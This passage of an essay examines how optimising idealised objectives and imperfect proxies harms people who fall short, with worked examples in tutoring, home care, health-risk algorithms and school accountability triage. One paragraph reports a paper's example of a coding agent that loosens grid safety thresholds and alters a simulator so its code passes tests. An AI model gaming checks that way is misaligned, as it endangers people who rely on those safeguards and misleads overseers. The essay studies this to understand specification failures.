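# Side effects of optimising an idealised objective on people who fall short of it

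## Optimising for an ideal, and the people who fall short of it

An idealised objective is a goal that sets a standard real people or conditions only partly meet. Examples of such standards are an excellent life, the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed, and a perfectly just society. Schools, governments and software can adopt such goals and then look for whichever action advances them most. This may harm people who fall short of the standard, even if nobody intends it. "Falling short" here means being below, or different from, what the objective treats as ideal, and implies no judgement of the person. Welfare economists, moral philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have each studied parts of the problem.

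Suppose the designers of a tutoring program want excellence, so they have it maximise a class's average mastery of mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 100. The class has five pupils, who all start at 50, and the program has 40 hours of individual tuition to allocate over a term. Four pupils gain 4 points for each hour, and the fifth, Ana, gains 1. An hour spent on Ana therefore adds 3 fewer points to the class total than an hour spent on anyone else, so the program gives her none. If the other four share the time equally, they finish at 90 and Ana stays at 50, for an average of 82. If all five pupils had received 8 hours each, Ana would have reached 58 and the others 82, for an average of 77.2.

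The program does not mention slow learners. The designers may have made a mistake in writing down what they meant by excellence, or this may be what pursuing excellence leads to when one person learns more slowly than the rest.

The numbers are invented, and real tutoring software need not behave this way. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a numerical reward) to adapt the help children got while learning about volume inside a story. In both studies, the children with the lowest pretest scores benefited most. When the weakest starters also gain the most per hour, maximising the average directs help to them. Everyone in Ana's class starts at the same level, and she loses her tuition because of her rate of gain.

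### The general form

An objective is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher meaning better. Optimisation is the search for the available action whose outcome has the highest number. When the outcome concerns several people, the objective usually takes this form:

$$\text{choose the action that maximises } W(u_1, \ldots, u_n)$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s score under that action, and $W$ is the aggregation rule, which combines everyone's scores into one number. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) describes such a function as summarising an entire population with diverse wishes. Economists call $W$ a social welfare function when the scores represent wellbeing.

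An ideal can enter this formula through the definition of $u_i$. The designers in Ana's case decided that mathematics is what counts, so being a gifted carpenter would not raise her score. A definition of fairness can also contain an ideal. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a paper on software that estimates from pupils' answers which skills they have learned, counts a tutoring system as equitable if it can teach every skill to any student in the least possible time. This definition assumes that all students can master all the skills, so it leaves out pupils who will never master some of them. The paper acknowledges that, in general, no system can meet the definition.

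The program also measures mastery only through answers to test questions. The test score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal its designers intend.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, Keith Hoskin reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. A search for high $M$ finds options with a high $G$, but also options where only $\xi$ is high. Someone who drafts basketball players on height alone, an example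 from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will sign some tall people who play badly and pass over shorter people who play well. The damage depends on how the discrepancy behaves, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) identifies cases in which the goal keeps rising with the proxy.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that using an unweighted average for $W$ takes a position on how benefits should be spread, even though it looks neutral. They describe a school that has money to help some pupils pass an exit exam and trains a model to predict which pupils the help will work for. Selecting pupils on those predictions maximises the number of successes, but ignores who succeeds and how much passing would matter to each of them. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a summed objective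 rates a population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 the same as one with everybody at 0.5.

Rosenfeld and Xu set out several alternatives to the average. Applied to Ana's class, with her four classmates always sharing their hours evenly, some of them give these results:

| What $W$ maximises | Ana's hours | Ana's score | Each classmate's score | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 50 | 90 | 82 |
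| Geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores) | 0 | 50 | 90 | 82 |
| Average minus 0.05 times the variance | 10.6 | 60.6 | 79.4 | 75.6 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Ana still gets nothing under the geometric mean. Its attraction, according to *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), is that it rewards overall gains while staying sensitive to people with low values, but that sensitivity doesn't guarantee them help. The geometric mean depends on the product of the scores, so each hour goes where it raises a score by the largest percentage. An hour raises Ana's score by 2 per cent and a classmate's by more than 4 per cent.

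Maximising the lowest score helps Ana, who ends up 20 points higher than under the average, but each of her four classmates ends up 20 points lower. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) describes this rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, as a weighted sum in which the worst-off person has weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0. A defender of the average can fairly say that her classmates' losses matter too, so Ana's score of 50 doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong.

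Designers do not always pick $W$ for moral reasons, either. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* acknowledges that its summed objective ignores distribution, but keeps it as a starting point. The paper concerns algorithms with a formal privacy guarantee, which limits how much one individual's data can affect the result. A minimum or a product is hard to reconcile with that guarantee because it falls to zero as soon as one person's score does. A sum of bounded scores is much easier to handle.

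### Kinds of ideal

Ana falls short of an ideal of excellence. Perfectionists hold that some lives and activities are objectively better than others and that people ought to promote the better ones. An objective built on this view places people on a scale, and those who fall short are lower on it than others.

An objective can instead aim at what people would want on reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists, as one possible target for AI, a system that does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed. This is worth considering because people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. A system that served only their existing preferences would help to keep them in that position. The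 ideal for each person is a better-informed version of herself, so almost everybody falls short, but nobody is ranked against anyone else. An ideal of reflection can still come close to an ideal of excellence. On some demanding accounts of rationality that Gabriel discusses, it is irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass, however much one wants to.

When the ideal is a perfectly just society, it is the real society that falls short, for example because its schools are unequal or many of its citizens ignore the rules. Individuals get hurt when a rule suited to the ideal is applied in these conditions. Admitting students to university by examination alone might be fair if every school were equally good, but where schools are unequal, it penalises pupils who had to attend bad ones. An ideal society can still be useful as a point of comparison. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek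 and Balwit, 2022) describes "ideal social alignment", in which society has complete preferences over every relevant choice and itself controls the AI system. The paper offers this as a conceptual benchmark rather than a guide to implementation, because members of real societies disagree.

Although the statistically typical person is nobody's ideal, designers often use her as the standard because they have the most data about people like her and a product that suits her suits many buyers. Anyone who differs from her, in any direction, falls short of that standard. For example, a tutor paced for the median pupil goes too fast for a slower pupil like Ana and too slowly for a prodigy.

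### Kinds of harm

What the program does to Ana is neglect. She remains in the count, and the optimum simply has nothing for her.

If the program could also decide who belongs to the class, it could exclude Ana from the count. Dropping her at the end of term would raise the average from 82 to 90 without anyone learning anything, but lower the total from 410 to 360. The program would therefore have an incentive to exclude her if its objective were the average, but not if it were the total, even though the two objectives are equivalent when the class is fixed. People can also be missing from the count from the start if no one collected data about them.

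Replacement is worse in this respect, because it raises both the average and the total. If a newcomer who already scores 90 replaces Ana, the average becomes 90 and the total 450. The formula includes a fifth score but doesn't specify whose it should be. Philosophers dispute whether anything of value is lost when a higher-scoring person replaces someone, but an objective of this form implicitly gives such a loss no weight.

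People who stay and are able to change face pressure to conform. Ana might give up carpentry, or learn to answer in the style that scores well on the test. Her score then rises, which counts as a success under the objective. The objective doesn't include what she lost by changing, unless the designers made it part of $u_i$.

Finally, a system can override people, acting against what they want to serve an ideal of what is good for them. People who are overridden may still have high scores, so looking for low values of $u_i$ won't find every harm. Korinek and Balwit imagine a true altruist who operates an AI system on behalf of society. If the altruist is wrong about what society prefers, or if society's preferences change, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator." Many people would protect individuals against this with rights, which Gabriel describes as claims that individuals hold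 against collectives and that resist aggregation. Rights are therefore awkward to include in an aggregation rule. Designers can subtract a penalty for each violation, but Korinek and Balwit note that it is difficult to say how large the penalty should be.

### Would the harm survive perfect specification?

Suppose Ana gets no tuition because she reads slowly and a timed test registers only a quarter of what she learns, even though she learns as fast as her classmates. The fault is then in the test used as a proxy. A better test would show that an hour of tuition helps her as much as it helps anyone else, and the program would no longer have a reason to pass her over.

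Suppose instead that the test was accurate. Then better measurement won't help, because the average really is highest with Ana at 50. If something is wrong, it is either the ideal (perhaps mastery of mathematics shouldn't decide who gets taught) or the decision to maximise it. Imagine that Ana gained 3.9 points an hour to her classmates' 4. Giving her an equal share of the hours would now lower the class average by only 0.16 of a point, but the program would still give her none. The fault here seems to lie with maximising rather than with the ideal of excellence, because a maximiser acts on any difference, however small.

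The question to ask about each harm is whether it would remain if the designers had specified and measured the objective perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defines the true goal as one that captures everything the developer intends, including fairness. That definition makes the question trivial, because a perfect specification would already contain whatever the class owes Ana, and any remaining neglect would be neglect the developer accepts. The question is useful only when asked about an ideal as its supporters state it, such as "excellence" rather than "excellence together with everything else that matters".

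Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can reach perfect specification in practice, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, and even a single person rarely has a coherent set of them. That seems right, and it makes the perfect case a thought experiment. The thought experiment still matters in practice, because better data will not remove a harm that occurs even under perfect specification. Most real cases will combine measurement error with harm that would remain without it. Ana may read slowly and also learn slowly, gaining 2 points an hour where the test shows 1. Her school could then pay for a better test that doubles her measured progress and still find that the program gives her no hours.

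## Objectives that leave some people out

The tutoring program counted Ana's score and still gave her no hours. A person whose score is missing from the formula is in a worse position, because nothing she loses can lower the number that the system maximises. The system can usually raise that number by taking things from her and giving them to someone whose score is included.

### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

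*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this argument into a mathematical model. A human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and relies on a robot to change them. Her utility $U(s_1, \ldots, s_L)$ goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Resources are limited, so the attributes must satisfy a constraint $C(s_1, \ldots, s_L) \le 0$, where $C$ also goes up with every attribute. Once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The human can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world to push the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

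The paper's example is a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. At the proxy's maximum, diversity and well-being are both zero and utility is 14.1, out of a possible 20. If the designers chose a different pair of attributes for the proxy, the two they left out would fall to zero instead.

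The first theorem shows more generally that if the process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy couldn't yet have been at its maximum.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which an attribute at its minimum is a disaster. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. The second is that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, regardless of the robot's method.

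Diminishing returns can produce the first condition. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Given two technical assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity declines towards zero as the attribute grows.

### Four clients and 100 hours

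This model has only one human, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. But each attribute can also represent one person's welfare, with $U$ as the total across people. This reading applies their model to a question they did not address.

Suppose a home-care agency has 100 hours of care a week to divide among four clients. A client who gets $x$ hours has welfare $\ln(x)$, so doubling a client's hours adds the same amount of welfare whether she starts with 2 hours or 20. The agency's scheduling software maximises total welfare. But nobody entered the file of the fourth client, Rosa, so the software counts only the welfare of the other three, who always share equally the hours Rosa doesn't get.

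| Rosa's hours | Proxy (three clients) | True total (four clients) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.66 | 12.88 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 1 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| 0.01 | 10.52 | 5.91 |
| 0.0001 | 10.52 | 1.31 |

The equal split in the first row gives the highest possible true total. By the time Rosa has 0.01 hours a week left (36 seconds), the proxy has risen by less than 1 and the true total has fallen by more than half. Cutting her time by a further factor of 100 still raises the proxy by 0.0003, so the software would continue, even though the true total drops by another 4.6. The true total can fall without limit because $\ln(x)$ has no lower bound. If the law guaranteed every client one hour a week, the software would have to stop at the third row, and the second condition for disaster would not be met.

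The size of the loss depends heavily on the formula for welfare. If a client's welfare is $\sqrt{x}$ instead, the equal split gives a total of 20. Leaving Rosa with nothing reduces the total to 17.3, a fall of only 13 per cent, although her own welfare falls to zero. (The recommender example has the same form, since each attribute there is the square root of the resources it uses.) A manager who checked the correct total, with all four clients in it, might attribute the drop to a bad month. The drop would be even easier to miss in a larger agency. With 100 clients sharing the hours and one omitted, the total falls by 0.5 per cent. A modest loss in the total is therefore poor evidence that no individual has suffered a severe one.

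Better specification removes this harm entirely. Once Rosa's file is in the system, the software gives each client 25 hours under either formula.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. In the first, the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits. Raising a suitably chosen proxy then always raises utility, because nothing outside the proxy changes. Rosa would keep her 25 hours, but if she had started with 1 hour, she would stay at 1, because the rule preserves whatever position an omitted person already has.

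In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer thought that holding things constant could be a mistake even where it is possible. If the proxy doesn't include the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree. Similarly, a robot that held Rosa's welfare constant would have to interfere if her health started to improve by itself. Practical versions of the idea, which penalise a system for its impact on the world, also have to deal with this problem.

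The second remedy lets the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the robot might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before she can react. In the worst case, her best option is to switch the robot off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, one that never wastes resources and lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as gains in the named ones require. The human names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, lets the robot run briefly, then updates the list. If the steps are small enough, each round raises utility.

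In the home-care example with $\ln(x)$, a client's sensitivity is $1/x$, which is highest for whoever has the fewest hours. Suppose the clients start with 40, 30, 20 and 10 hours, and the proxy can name at most three clients. The agency should omit the client with 40 hours. The software moves some of her hours to the others, the agency revises the list, and the rounds can continue until everyone has about 25. The objective is always incomplete, but this does no damage because the agency always omits people who are relatively well off.

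The same reviewer pointed out that calculating the sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew that function could give it to the robot directly. This seems to me the more damaging criticism.

 

Rough estimates might be good enough in practice, but the agency would still have to know that Rosa exists and how little care she gets. Her file is missing, so it knows neither.

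### How restrictive is the model?

A second reviewer at NeurIPS complained that the results depend heavily on the assumption that utility and resource use rise with every attribute, and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem. The reviewer read the second theorem as close to a tautology: utility can fall without limit unless the robot can move arbitrarily far without that happening. The reviewer nevertheless valued the paper as a thought experiment, and raised its score after the authors agreed to simplify the model. Treating it as a thought experiment is fair, because the theorems identify assumptions that are enough for disaster, but somebody still has to check whether a given system meets them.

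The model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post about optimising flawed measurements, allows every attribute to rise for a while if the starting state leaves resources unused. The attributes start to conflict when those resources run out. A commenter's objection that the model leaves no room for changes without trade-offs, such as sleeping in one's bed instead of on the floor, is therefore only partly right.

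The assumption about resources causes more trouble when the attributes are people. It implies that lowering Rosa's welfare always frees something for the other clients, which is often false. If Rosa also cooks for one of them, cutting her care may leave him worse off, so the software will protect her to some extent because this helps him. That protection would end if she stopped cooking. Omission is most dangerous for people whose welfare doesn't affect anyone the objective includes.

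### Health costs in place of health needs

Some people are left out because their files are missing, but more often everyone is in the data and the proxy omits something that matters more for some people than for others. The best-known case comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that used each patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of need.

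According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers derived risk scores from insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in one large health system. They then used medical records to compare the two groups' chronic conditions and biomarkers at each level of predicted risk. If the score had tracked need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. But Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

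The algorithm could predict costs well and still produce this gap. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The cost data left out illness that nobody had paid to treat. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a different label (the quantity the algorithm learns to predict) that combined predicted costs with predictions about health. This reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84 per cent.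 On either figure, most of the harm came from the choice of proxy. If the number of places stays the same, however, some white patients who would have received extra help lose it to sicker Black patients.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Health costs were a poor guide to need even before anyone built an algorithm on them, but other proxies work until someone starts using them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A warehouse can illustrate all four. Its manager wants good work and measures how many items each worker picks per hour.

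Regressional Goodhart occurs when people are selected on an inexact measure, such as when basketball players are drafted on height alone. If a warehouse manager keeps the workers who pick the most items in a trial week, a skilled picker assigned to distant aisles can lose her job to a weaker one assigned to near ones. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because it affects every inexact measure.

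In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where it was a good guide. Suppose workers who pick 100 items an hour also make fewer mistakes than those who pick 60. The manager then demands 150, a rate nobody has tried, and a worker with arthritis is the first to get hurt. Rosa's case is partly extremal too. The total for three clients tracks the total for four perfectly when all four share any change in the agency's budget equally, but this relationship breaks down once the software starts moving hours between clients.

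The causal variant occurs when the manager's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. If he splits boxed orders and counts each item separately, most workers' counts go up without any more work being done. Wardrobes can't be split, so a man who moves them now looks like the slowest person in the building. This can happen even if the manager understands exactly how counts relate to work.

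Finally, people with their own aims may exploit the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. Their example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Similarly, workers who know they are scored on the number of items they handle can take the light ones and leave the heavy ones to a new colleague, whose score then suffers. Targets for schools and hospitals can create similar incentives.

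### How hard to push a flawed proxy

Under regressional Goodhart, an option with a very high score is usually still a good one, but *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that this depends on how common very large errors are. The post treats the proxy as the true value plus an error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, and assumes that the error is independent of the true value.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of more than 5 standard deviations is less than 1 per cent as common as one of more than 4, so very high scores tend to reflect some real value as well as a lucky error. Large errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, if the chance of an error greater than $x$ is proportional to $1/x^2$, errors above 5 are 64 per cent as common as errors above 4. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the options with the highest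 scores are mostly those with enormous errors, and their expected true value falls back to the average of all options.

An optimised choice is no worse than a random one if the errors are independent of the true value, but it can be worse if they are not. This matters for people unlike most of those in the data, such as a home-care client with a rare condition. The software may badly misjudge how certain schedules would affect her, and a wide search is likely to find the schedules it overrates.

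A proxy can help at first and do harm later even without random error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically. They describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving more weight to earlier steps. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true reward.

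An example with two clients shows the same geometry. An agency has 20 hours to assign. Ben gains half a point of welfare per hour, and Rosa gains one point per hour but can't use more than 5 hours. The true objective is their combined welfare, and the proxy counts only Ben's. At the start Rosa has 5 hours and the other 15 are unassigned, so the total welfare is 5. The software gives Ben the spare hours, which raises the total to 12.5. It can then raise the proxy further only by giving him Rosa's hours too. That raises Ben's welfare from 7.5 to 10 but lowers Rosa's from 5 to 0, so the total falls to 10.

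Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true rewards and a range of proxies for each. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping training early, which needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. With the proxy scaled to length 1, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled falls below $\sin\theta$.

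For Ben and Rosa the angle is 45 degrees, and its sine is about 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance while the software is handing out spare hours, but only 0.45 once it starts taking Rosa's. That is below 0.71, so the rule stops the software in time. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle, including many that would have gone on rising. If the designers underestimate the angle, the protection can fail completely.

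Stopping early protects the total, but that may not be enough to protect Rosa. If the two rates were swapped, Ben would gain a point per hour and Rosa half a point. Taking her hours would then yield 0.89 per unit of distance, so the rule would let the software continue until she had no hours left. The total would rise from 17.5 to 20. Rosa would be in the same position as Ana, and including Rosa in the objective wouldn't help her.

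### How much would designers have to specify?

Adding one client's file to a scheduling system takes very little information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe in general, when the system is highly capable and the objective judges only outcomes. They compare a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and be useless but harmless, with a very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective, which may rearrange the world into something worthless. They define a catastrophe as an outcome below some threshold between these two, so causing one takes competence.

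Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p} \, d(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any single outcome by aiming for it. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\varepsilon$ reflects how well things go when a system maximises an arbitrary objective. The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no random variables with those probabilities, and it grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

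With a threshold of 0.5, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach their pessimistic conclusion because they have far more extreme values in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer would need millions or billions of outcomes to have enough alternatives when the first ones prove unattainable. The theorem doesn't establish that real problems involve values this extreme.

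It also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences have more structure than this, so someone who learns that it is bad to leave Rosa without care can infer the same about the next client. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

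The paper adds to Rosa's case a reason to doubt that fixing omissions one at a time will be enough. In its example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers could rule out either move after discovering it, but they could not list every such move in advance. The paper suggests limiting the system's capabilities and continuing to update the objective. The second remedy resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revisable proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy containing very little information can do better than uninformed action if optimisation is weak enough, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

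### When the goal outruns the proxy

Optimising a proxy can also increase the goal by more than the proxy. If a goal $V$ falls behind its proxy $U$ under optimisation, then the goal $V' = 2U - V$ runs ahead of $U$ by the same amount. Imperfect correlation is equally compatible with $V$ and $V'$, so it can't by itself explain why optimising a proxy should do harm. This "reverse Goodhart" objection is correct, and anyone who predicts harm needs a further reason to expect $V$ rather than $V'$.

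When resources are scarce, raising the proxy can harm the goal. In Rosa's case, the software raises the proxy by taking hours from her, because it doesn't count her, and diminishing returns make her losses larger than the others' gains. More generally, a correlation observed under ordinary conditions persists under extreme ones only if something causes it to. Otherwise, we should expect the goal to drift back towards its average, which is disappointing but not necessarily disastrous.

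An omitted person can lose everything even when the true goal rises by more than the proxy. In the earlier example, four clients each have welfare $\sqrt{x}$. If the three counted clients really gain four times as much as the software records, moving all of Rosa's hours to them raises the proxy from 15 to 17.3 and the true total from 65 to 69.3. A complete and accurate objective would have given her about 2 of the 100 hours.

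## Avoiding, burdening or changing people who lower the score

Entering Rosa's file solved her problem because an hour of care did as much for her as for anyone else. Other people are already counted, and they lower the score. For example, a surgeon's published death rate includes her sickest patients, so the rate may look better if she declines to operate on them. An organisation protecting its score can avoid such people, leave them with the burden of making themselves acceptable, or change them until they no longer lower the score.

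### Pupils near the pass mark

Four pupils score 20, 55, 58 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 60. Their school has seven hours of extra help to give, each hour raises any pupil's score by one point, and the school wants as many passes as possible. The pupil at 80 already passes, and the pupil at 20 would need 40 hours. If the school gives five hours to the pupil at 55 and two to the pupil at 58, the number of passes rises from one to three, and no other division of the hours achieves that. The weakest pupil learns as fast as the others but gets no help, because raising his score from 20 to 27 would not add a pass.

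Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* opens with a consultant advising teachers to colour the pupils who will definitely pass green, those who could pass with a little help yellow and the hopeless cases red, then concentrate on the yellow ones. Education researchers call this triage. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law of 2002, gave schools a reason to do it by judging them mainly on the share of pupils who reached their state's proficiency standard and penalising schools that missed their targets.

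Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago, where the district had introduced a similar system in 1996, six years before the federal law. They compared fifth-graders who took the tests after each reform with earlier fifth-graders who had started from similar scores. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. Triage predicts this pattern, although it shows only that the weakest pupils missed out on a gain, not that they got worse.

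Matthew Springer, who wrote the *Education Next* article, looked for the same pattern in a western state and did not find it. He had three years of data on 300,000 pupils, who took a maths test each autumn and spring. If schools practise triage, gains should be largest for pupils at the pass mark and shrink with distance from it in either direction. Because very low scores tend to rise on a second test even without real progress, Springer compared each pupil only with others who had started at about the same level.

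In schools that had missed the federal target the year before, the weakest pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as pupils just below the pass mark. Pupils who were already proficient didn't lose ground in these schools. Springer warned that his results might not apply elsewhere because the state was unusually white and rural, with small schools.

### Why some schools practise triage and others don't

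The level of the pass mark probably explains part of the disagreement. With a pass mark of 25, the school in the example would give five hours to the pupil at 20, and the other two hours couldn't help anyone else pass. With a pass mark of 65, all seven hours would go to the pupil at 58, and the pupil at 55 would become one of the hopeless cases.

North Carolina provides something close to a test of this, because it raised its standards for maths in 2006 and for reading in 2008. The share of pupils counted as proficient fell from 89 to 64 per cent in maths and from 88 to 59 per cent in reading. Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, used records of about 500,000 pupils to examine how the higher standards changed the effect of missing the federal target. In maths, the effect on pupils near the standard rose by 0.216 standard deviations.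 The increase was 0.069 smaller for pupils well below the standard and 0.111 smaller for those well above it.

These figures are evidence of triage only in a relative sense, because the weakest pupils still had an increase of about 0.15 (0.216 minus 0.069). In reading, their shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance.

In *Status versus Growth*, Ladd and Lauen (2009) examined data from the same state from 1997 to 2007, before the standards rose. On average, only about a fifth of pupils were below grade level in that period. They found no evidence that schools under pressure abandoned their weakest pupils. Their model of a school's incentives predicts this, since a low standard leaves fewer pupils too far behind to be worth the effort.

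Who benefits also depends on the form of the help. In the example, the school can give an hour of help to one pupil and not another, but a better maths lesson reaches the whole class. Ladd and Lauen describe Randall Reback's research on Texas in the 1990s, which found that the weakest pupils made larger gains than expected even if they had no chance of passing. Reback suggested that schools under pressure in maths had improved basic teaching for everyone. For reading, they may have taken some pupils out of class to teach them in small groups, which makes it easier to favour one pupil over another.

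Triage may also change what pupils learn for the test without changing how much they learn overall. *Measure for Measure* (2014) found that teachers emphasised test-specific skills with pupils near the pass mark, but found no effect on inequality in other tests of similar skills when those tests had no consequences for the school. If so, pupils the school passes over may miss lessons in answering particular kinds of question, which is a smaller loss than the official scores suggest.

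Schools can also remove weak pupils from the tested group. Ladd and Lauen cite studies in which schools did this by disciplining pupils selectively or reclassifying them as needing special education. The western state's rules limited this by requiring schools to test at least 95 per cent of the pupils in each demographic group.

### Rewarding growth instead of passes

When the target is average growth, a point gained near the pass mark counts no more than any other. In the four-pupil example, seven hours raise the average by the same amount whoever receives them, so the school no longer has a reason to prefer the pupils at 55 and 58, but it has no reason to prefer the pupil at 20 either. If the pupil at 20 gained only half a point an hour, a school maximising average growth would again give him nothing, just as the tutoring program gave nothing to Ana.

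North Carolina had used growth targets since 1996/97, and teachers lost a bonus if their school missed its target. Ladd and Lauen compared pupils' results in years when their school was under pressure with their results in other years. In schools that had missed only the growth target, the weakest pupils gained about 0.06 standard deviations in maths relative to pupils just above grade level, and the strongest gained about 0.04. In schools that had missed only the federal passing target, weak pupils gained but strong pupils fell behind, especially in reading.

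The study measures only how the gains differed between groups, so it can't show whether pupils would have learned more with no targets at all.

England's main measure of secondary schools used to be the percentage of pupils with at least five good grades, including English and maths. In 2015/16 the government replaced it with Progress 8, which compares pupils' results with those of others who had similar earlier attainment. FFT Education Datalab defined borderline pupils as those with a 40 to 60 per cent chance of good grades in both English and maths. After the change, pupils below the borderline gained 0.07 standard deviations relative to borderline pupils, and those above it gained 0.01.

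The larger figure is about an eighth of a grade in each subject. The government announced the new measure in October 2013, so some of the change may have begun before it took effect. The researchers called their results supportive but "not clinching." The results are consistent with some schools having modestly favoured borderline pupils before the change.

### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons later that year. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons wouldn't be penalised for taking difficult cases.

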